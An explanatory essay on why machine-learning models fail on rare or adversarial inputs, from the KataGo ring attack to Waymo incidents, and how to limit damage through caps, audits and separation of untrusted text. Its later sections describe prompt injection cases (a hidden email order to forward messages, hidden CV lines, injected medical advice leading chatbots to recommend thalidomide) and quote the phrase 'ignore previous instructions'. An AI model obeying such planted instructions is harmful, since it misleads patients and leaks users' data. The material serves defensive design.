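Most of the errors an attacker can find may also never occur on real inputs. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial image task with a known true boundary between the classes. Adversarial examples existed almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Allowing only images that the task itself could produce removed 90% of these errors. Most of the rest lay near the true boundary and resembled test images that people also find difficult.

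However, unusual events don't resemble random noise either. Fog changes a whole picture in a coordinated way, and resistance to small attacks is weak evidence of how well a model will handle it. In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with a severe change in contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Another of their networks, trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, classified 57% of very noisy photographs correctly but 10% of versions saved as compressed JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference.

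### Ordinary photographs that fool models

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that a common network, ResNet-50, got wrong. They downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of object and animal from public websites and tested two versions of the network on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the right label more than 15% confidence. They then picked clear pictures from the rest by hand.

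The resulting test, ImageNet-A, was also hard for networks that had played no part in selecting its images. DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard photographs of the same 200 classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%.

Many of the errors came from backgrounds and textures. Networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. The predicted label changed between unrelated classes in successive frames of a swimming alligator, and networks labeled other pictures of the alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

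An accuracy of 2% doesn't mean the network would fail on 98% of unusual photographs, because the researchers kept only failures. The selection process gives a better idea of how common failures were. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 (11%) passed the automatic filter. Some of those may have been unclear or wrongly labelled, so the true failure rate on clear photographs could be lower, but it was probably still substantial.

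Newer models have largely solved this test. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, report 92.6% for their largest model, slightly above the human estimate. Three models with about 100 million parameters in their image networks scored between 45% and 62%, so a company that runs a small model to save money may still see many of the same failures.

The improvement came from larger models, more data and better training recipes. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on these photographs, so the same remedy can affect natural and deliberate failures differently. The 92.6% score is also limited because the photographs are ones that a much older network got wrong. If researchers selected photographs the same way using the newest model, they would get a different set, and that model would do badly on it.

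### KataGo and the ring

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program published in 2019, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines how the game might continue. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

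In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position to predict KataGo's reply, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

The first adversary exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early. It then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

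They trained a second adversary against this version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It found a more serious weakness:

1. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones.
2. It gradually surrounds the ring while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. It captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

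The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that level of search. When it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

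The adversary loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats top professionals, so skill at ordinary Go can't explain the adversary's wins over KataGo.

One of the researchers, the amateur player Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games and used it without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. The strategy also worked against several other strong Go programs.

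### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing a ring.

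In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after more than doubling the special training, and also tested two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might be why the program misjudged large rings.

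| Defence | Positions examined per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won only 4% of games against deep search won 81% at 512 positions. The final attacker from the nine rounds did better against deep search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 positions, so the 4% is less encouraging than it looks. The adversary in the first row found a new trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. All the others in the table used rings.

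Defending against a known adversary took fairly little compute, and each defended program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against. But KataGo had to learn separately to handle rings with slightly different shapes or contents, whereas people can learn to handle them all at once. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that the convolutional architecture isn't the cause. The cause may be self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring.

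*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations in which a game-playing program fails. MADRID is much faster than the method used on KataGo because it doesn't have to train an opponent, but the work reports no new test of KataGo.

The attack on KataGo is better evidence about rare events than an altered photograph is, because every position in these games came from legal moves. But the natural failure rate was very low. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. A reliability estimate based on those years of games would have been accurate for similar games but badly wrong once people learned the trick. The attack showed which positions KataGo misjudges, but how often they occur depends on who is playing.

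### Two failures without an attack on a model

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A video also showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold vehicles back. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

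Nobody had put stickers on a sign or projected patterns onto a vehicle. It is unclear from the reports whether the cars failed to detect the closures or detected them and chose the wrong route, so the failure may not have been an error of perception.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. The cars could still perform poorly in construction zones, because rare situations have little effect on the overall crash rate.

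Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles everywhere, and driverless cars have 0.18. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 runs through a road closure, where the driverless cars are 100 times as dangerous as a human driver. Those miles add 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 crashes per million miles to the driverless average, raising it to 0.19, and the company can still report 81% fewer crashes than human drivers. These numbers are invented, but they show why regulators have to look at particular situations as well as the average.

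In the second case, real attackers targeted a news agency's account rather than a model. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, briefly reducing the combined value of the S&P 500 companies by about $136 billion. Prices recovered almost as quickly once it became clear that the report was false.

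Some trading firms were already using programs that read the news and traded on it. The speed of the fall suggests that automated trading contributed, although people also sold shares and the two effects are hard to separate. A program that labeled the post as very bad news had classified the text correctly. The problem was that it could trigger a trade based on one unconfirmed report, and testing it with slightly altered headlines would not have revealed this.

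### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a company tests a model on 10,000 randomly chosen cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

At 95% confidence, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, so a model that makes a million decisions could still fail about 300 times.

If a model passes a large number of tests, N, without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/N. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million decisions therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. By the same rule, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an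 accident to be 95% confident that its cars are worth using.

A particular rare situation may not appear in the tests. If one case in 10,000 involves a closure, a test of 10,000 random cases has a 37% chance of containing none. The model could then fail at every closure and still get a perfect score.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the cases the model will meet in use. Results from ordinary games between strong players could not have provided a useful upper limit on how often KataGo would lose to people who knew about the ring.

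### Searching for failures without losing the odds

Uesato and colleagues developed a method that uses an adversary to find rare failures and can still estimate how often they happen. They tested it on simulated agents that either drove a car around a track or kept a human figure standing. The adversary could choose only starting conditions that the simulator might have produced anyway, such as the shape of the track, so every failure it found could also happen by chance.

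1. During training, record each starting condition and whether the agent failed. Agents fail often at this stage, so there are plenty of examples.
2. Train a second model on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random and run the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
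4. Repeat until the agent fails.

Random testing took a median of 110,000 attempts to make the standing agent fall, while the guided search took 33. For the driving agent, random testing took a median of 1,000 attempts to find a failure and the guided search took 5. Training the standing agent had taken up to 300,000 attempts. Even if the researchers had run another 300,000 as random tests, they would have had about a 7% chance of seeing no failure.

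A search that favours difficult cases makes an agent look worse than it is. To correct for this, Uesato and colleagues give a failure less weight if the search was more likely to pick that case than chance was:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [natural probability / probability in the search] × (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise)

For example, suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, but a tester uses hairpins in half of 1,000 runs. Each failure on a hairpin then gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If there are 10 such failures and no others, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 2 in 10,000. A thousand random runs would include only about 10 hairpins and would probably show no failures.

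With this correction, estimating the driving agent's failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 750 runs, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the standing figure, it took 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

This answers much of the objection that attackers find only failures that never happen, but it requires knowing the natural probability of each case. A simulator provides these probabilities only for the events it includes, and nobody has a complete list of what can happen on a freeway. If the simulator contains no construction closures, the search can't find a failure at one.

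The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. KataGo shows that this can be wrong. An attack on an early version worked poorly against later ones, and the ring attack that beat the newest version worked poorly against that early one. A predictor trained on the early version's losses might therefore have missed the ring attack.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

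Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures of language models before seeing them. A chatbot may get through a thousand test prompts without giving dangerous instructions, then give them when millions of people use it. A prompt that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one when sent again, because language models choose their words partly at random. The researchers therefore estimated the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test prompt, instead of recording only whether it happened.

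Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts grows. If p is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

−log(−log p) ≈ A + B · log n

The constants A and B come from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Under the formula, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

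Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, or chances of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

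The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, with prompts asking for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all such tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average prompt. The forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down.

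An error of a factor of ten is large for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but a rough warning is more useful than a count of zero failures. The forecasts can still be wrong if the ten riskiest prompts are unrepresentative. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the original sample, so forecasts for billions of prompts would extrapolate much further.

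The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. It can estimate the risk from more questions of the same kind, but not from a new use of the model or from an attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt until it works.

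## How should a decision system be built if its model is fragile?

A company that lets a model make decisions can try to make the model harder to fool, or it can limit the damage each wrong answer does. Limiting the damage is usually the better place to start, because it also helps with failures nobody has found yet.

### The case for assuming failure

Treating a model as fragile means assuming that some input will make it fail and that this input will eventually arrive, either by attack or by chance. The designer then builds the rest of the system to limit the damage from that failure.

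It is safe to assume that an attacker could fool the model. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier known gets about a quarter of images wrong under attack. It is less certain that someone will try, since many models never attract an attacker. But a lack of past attacks is weak evidence that none will come. For example, people had used KataGo for years before the ring attack.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a language model to a "confused deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider doesn't have. Programmers can normally repair one, but he argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate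 the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

This argument sets no limit on precautions, which is a problem because every check costs money or delays honest users. A company can't work out how much to spend just by assuming that its model will fail.

### The case against buying a robust model

Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris tried to work out when a robust model is worth its price in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, which appeared in 2023 and in a later version in 2025. Leaving out the cost of training, an ordinary model and a robust one are equally good when

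cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is how much lower the robust model's accuracy is, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error under attack costs cₐ. The left side is the ordinary model's expected cost per decision, assuming every attack succeeds. The right side is the robust model's expected cost, assuming its error rate is the same on attacked inputs as on others, which favors the robust model.

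If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to z = pA. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs coming from attackers, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, but the most robust CIFAR-10 models lose about six points.

The answer changes if an attack costs more than an ordinary error. Solving the same equation with cₐ set at 100 times cₙ gives a break-even loss of about 48 points of accuracy, so a robust model with 48% accuracy would be the cheaper choice. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much. An honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, or a court can make them, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

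The case against robust models therefore rests mostly on attacks being rare, for which the evidence is thinner. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to assign values of p to different kinds of attack. They put poisoning close to zero, which looks too low for language models trained on scraped web pages, since 250 documents have been enough to plant a simple backdoor. Their doubts about evasion by outsiders are better supported. In one experiment they cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with perfect knowledge.

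They also examined eight supposedly real-world attacks and found a cheaper remedy outside the model for most of them. One exception was the antivirus product Cylance. Attackers could take apart their own copy of the program and find strings of text that made malicious files look harmless, so a more robust model was one of the few remedies available. They recommend robust models for the riskiest uses in governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other companies' software. Other companies should include robust models in their long-term plans, because attacking the model may become the easiest way in once they have fixed their other weaknesses.

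Both sides expect models to remain fallible and want most of the protection to be outside the model. They disagree about what to do when an attack seems unlikely. The formula gives no reason to adopt a robust model when p is close to zero, but a limit on losses can still be worthwhile because it has little downside and p can rise suddenly once someone finds an attack that works.

### An insurance claims system

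Suppose an insurer's model decides a million claims of £1,000 each and wrongly pays 1 in 10,000. Chance errors then cost

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × £1,000 = £100,000

Now an attacker finds a pattern that the model always pays, perhaps a certain combination of repair codes and photographs, and uses it 5,000 times:

5,000 × £1,000 = £5 million

These claims are about 0.5% of the total, but they cost 50 times as much as all the chance errors. If the insurer pays out on 50 similar claims and then holds the rest until a person has checked them, the loss from this pattern stops at

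50 × £1,000 = £50,000

The model is as easy to fool as before. A robust model that blocked the attack entirely could easily be worse value. If it raised the rate of wrongful payments from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, chance errors would cost £1 million.

The £50,000 cap depends on which claims count as similar. An attacker who learns the rule can look for more patterns that fool the model and submit 49 claims with each, and 100 patterns would bring in £4.9 million. A broader definition of similarity is harder to evade but flags more honest customers. After a hailstorm, for example, thousands of people may submit nearly identical claims for dented cars. The person checking also has to recognise the fraud, and may approve the fifty-first claim because it looks like the fifty that the insurer has already paid.

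### Controlling inputs and attempts

The insurer can also control who sends claims. Raff and colleagues suggest barriers such as a credit card or a security key, which work as long as they are harder to defeat than the model. In a fraud against a Chinese government tax office, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face recognition check, then sent invoices under other people's identities and collected $77 million. Registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have made this much harder.

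An insurer has to accept claims from its customers, who are the people who gain from a wrongful payment. Checking identities helps to trace fraud and makes it harder to open a thousand accounts, but it doesn't show that a claim is honest. An attacker who takes over an authorised person's computer also gets that person's access.

Limiting queries slows down an attacker who has to search for a failing input by querying the system. At 100 queries per account per day, the label-only attack that needed a median of 2.7 million queries would need 27,000 accounts to finish in a day. The limit does much less against an attacker who develops the input on a substitute model and submits only the finished version, or who hides a plainly worded instruction in a document without testing it first. Raff and colleagues also suggest retraining the model regularly, so that an attack stops working after a while.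 Because attacks often transfer between models trained on similar data, some will probably still work on the retrained model.

### Deciding when to trust an answer

Many systems pass a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. This helps with borderline cases that nobody has manipulated, but the confidence comes from the same model that the attacker is fooling. An attack can leave a model with high confidence in a wrong answer, as the ring attack did with KataGo. An attacker can also aim for low confidence to overload the reviewers.

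A second model adds less protection if it tends to fail on the same inputs as the first. Suppose that 1% of an attacker's attempts fool each of two models. If the models fail independently, 1 attempt in 10,000 fools both. If half of the attempts that fool the first also fool the second, 1 in 200 fools both. Shared failures are likely in medicine, where most of the best image classifiers have the same basic structure, according to *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology. A check is more independent if it uses different evidence. For example, an insurer that receives a photograph of a damaged car could ask the garage whether it repaired the car, since altering the photograph doesn't alter the garage's records.

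Human review is useful because people and models make different mistakes, but it needs time. A reviewer with 400 claims to check in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If one claim in 10,000 leads to a wrongful payment, that reviewer would see one about every 25 working days and could easily get used to approving everything. The same person would probably do better with ten suspicious claims a day and 48 minutes for each. Reviewers also need to see what the model saw, which for a CV means the extracted text, where a hidden line is visible.

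### Limiting the consequences

A wrong answer does less harm if the system limits what it can trigger. The insurer might let the model approve claims up to £1,000 and send anything larger to a person, or limit the total it can pay in a day. Attackers respond to the limit on claim size by splitting large claims into small ones. The daily limit can stop payments to honest customers on an unusually busy day, and an attacker could use it up deliberately to cause disruption. Still, such limits work even when nobody recognises the attack. A cap on the size of trades would have restrained a program that reacted to the false report of explosions at the White House.

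Making actions reversible gives people time to notice a mistake. If the insurer holds each payment for three days, it can cancel a suspicious batch before the money leaves. The delay helps only if someone reviews the payments during those three days. Some actions can't be undone, such as giving a patient a drug or sending a confidential file, so someone has to check them beforehand.

Monitoring makes the delay useful. Raff and colleagues recommend that every company audit a random sample of its model's decisions, which also puts an upper limit on p. In the claims example, an audit of 1,000 random claims would have less than a 1% chance of missing all 5,000 of the attacker's claims. If the attacker had stopped after 50, that chance would be 95%. Random audits therefore tend to catch large attacks but miss small ones, which suits an insurer that has already capped its losses from each pattern.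 They don't help if the auditors mistake the fraudulent claims for genuine ones.

### Agents that read untrusted text

An agent needs firmer limits, because a planted instruction can make it do anything its tools allow. David C advises designers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He is wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

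A designer can instead keep untrusted text away from the choice of actions. Take the agent that has to summarise an inbox in which one email contains a hidden order to forward a month of messages:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a plan: fetch the emails, summarise them, show the user the summary.
2. An ordinary program carries out the plan and allows only the actions in it.
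3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
4. If this model obeys the hidden order, all it can do is write text. The program won't forward anything, because forwarding isn't in the plan.

The attacker has fooled the model but hasn't obtained the messages. The program should also display the summary as plain text, because a link or remote image could carry private information to the attacker's website. The attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by making it leave out a warning from the bank. Similarly, a model that reads CVs and can return only a number from 1 to 10 can't email anyone, but an applicant may still get a 10 by hiding a line in the CV.

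Separation is harder when the action depends on the untrusted text. If the user asks an agent to pay this morning's invoice, the amount and account number have to come from the email. The program can track where these values came from and ask the user to confirm them, or it can pay only accounts the user has paid before. David C points to two 2025 papers, by Debenedetti and colleagues and by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, that address prompt injection through system design.

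He also likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the insurer's model from approving payment after reading a customer's documents, since customers can't approve their own claims. The model could extract the facts and leave the decision to a separate set of rules, although false facts would still lead to a wrong payment. The rule also removes much of agents' appeal, which is that they act on what they read.

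### Medical decisions

In medicine, the people who supply the data often have a stake in the answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) uses American medical billing as its main example. Doctors describe each visit with standard codes, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to flag claims that look fraudulent. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended listing the conditions that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. A doctor who follows this advice submits accurate codes but still chooses the input to get a particular output.

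Finlayson and colleagues found no sophisticated attacks in health care, but expected that the same incentives would produce them as insurers automated more decisions. To show that such an attack was possible, they altered a photograph of a harmless mole so that a classifier labeled it malignant with 100% confidence. If an insurer required such a result before paying for surgery, a dishonest clinic would have a reason to alter its photographs.

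Raff and colleagues are sceptical of attacks on medical images because someone who has broken into a hospital's computers can simply edit the patient's record. That is true of intruders, but not of a clinic that sends its own pictures to an insurer. For the clinic, falsifying a record is plainly fraud, whereas photographing a mole from a favourable angle is hard to prove and may not even be against the rules. Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) puts attacks "nowhere close" to the top of its concerns about medical models, behind problems such as changes in the patient population. It suggests asking, for each system, whether the people sending in data and the people running the model want different things.

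Billing has since moved in the direction they described. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents American health insurers, blames AI billing tools for about $942 million in extra costs over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). BCBSA had earlier estimated that $2.3 billion in spending may be tied to such tools. It also found that some hospitals were recording many more cases of anaemia after childbirth without a matching rise in treatment. Vendors reply that the tools correct years of incomplete records, and the American Hospital Association calls the insurers' accusations unsubstantiated (*Fact Sheet*, 2026).

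Both sides have money at stake, and we can't tell from the figures which side is right. A hospital that used to leave out true diagnoses would also record more of them with the new software, without treating anyone differently. Higher bills don't show that anyone fooled an insurer's model, either.

Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image when the camera takes it. If the image that reaches the model has a different hash, somebody has changed it. This would catch the altered mole image, but not a clinic that tilts the camera or picks the most useful of twenty photographs. Human review is also weaker than usual here, because doctors often disagree about borderline moles, and an attacker can alter only those images.

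Chatbots that give medical advice can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in a patient's message. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Partway through, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message to elicit an unsafe recommendation, sometimes citing invented studies. The models gave that recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without the instructions. Two of the models failed in all 36 conversations and the third in 30, so a clinic that asked all three and acted only on a unanimous answer would have stopped 6 of 36 attacks.

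Larger models did little better in a follow-up test in October 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. These models are now old, and the follow-up was very small. The attack also assumed malicious code in the patient's browser, and code that can rewrite the patient's question could presumably also rewrite the answer on the screen without fooling any model.

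Lee and colleagues conclude that the main defence must be to stop the injection, because manipulated advice is hard to tell from ordinary advice. That seems right for their milder cases, such as recommending red ginseng for diabetes. But a fixed rule blocking thalidomide for pregnant patients would work however persuasive the invented studies were, provided that the pregnancy status came from the medical record and not the conversation. Limiting the model's access to records similarly helps protect privacy. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a hospital's model to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV. The model could not produce that list if it could open only the current patient's record.

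### Laws and official guidance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks providers should guard against. The law sets no minimum for robust accuracy but requires solutions that suit the system's circumstances and risks, so a provider could probably rely partly on protections outside the model. Systems must resist manipulation by "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that may not cover a clinic authorised to submit its own pictures. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details.

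Article 15 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. It was due to take effect for many of them in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it, partly because the standards were late. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* gives hiring and credit as examples of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second.

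In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Organisations that use it are expected to govern, map, measure and manage their risks, but they decide how much risk to accept.

In the NCSC's advice on prompt injection, David C says developers and the managers responsible for a system should understand that no product will remove the risk, and should beware of any that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Marking outside text as data can make attacks harder, but he considers fixed limits outside the model more important. He also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to succeed, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack.
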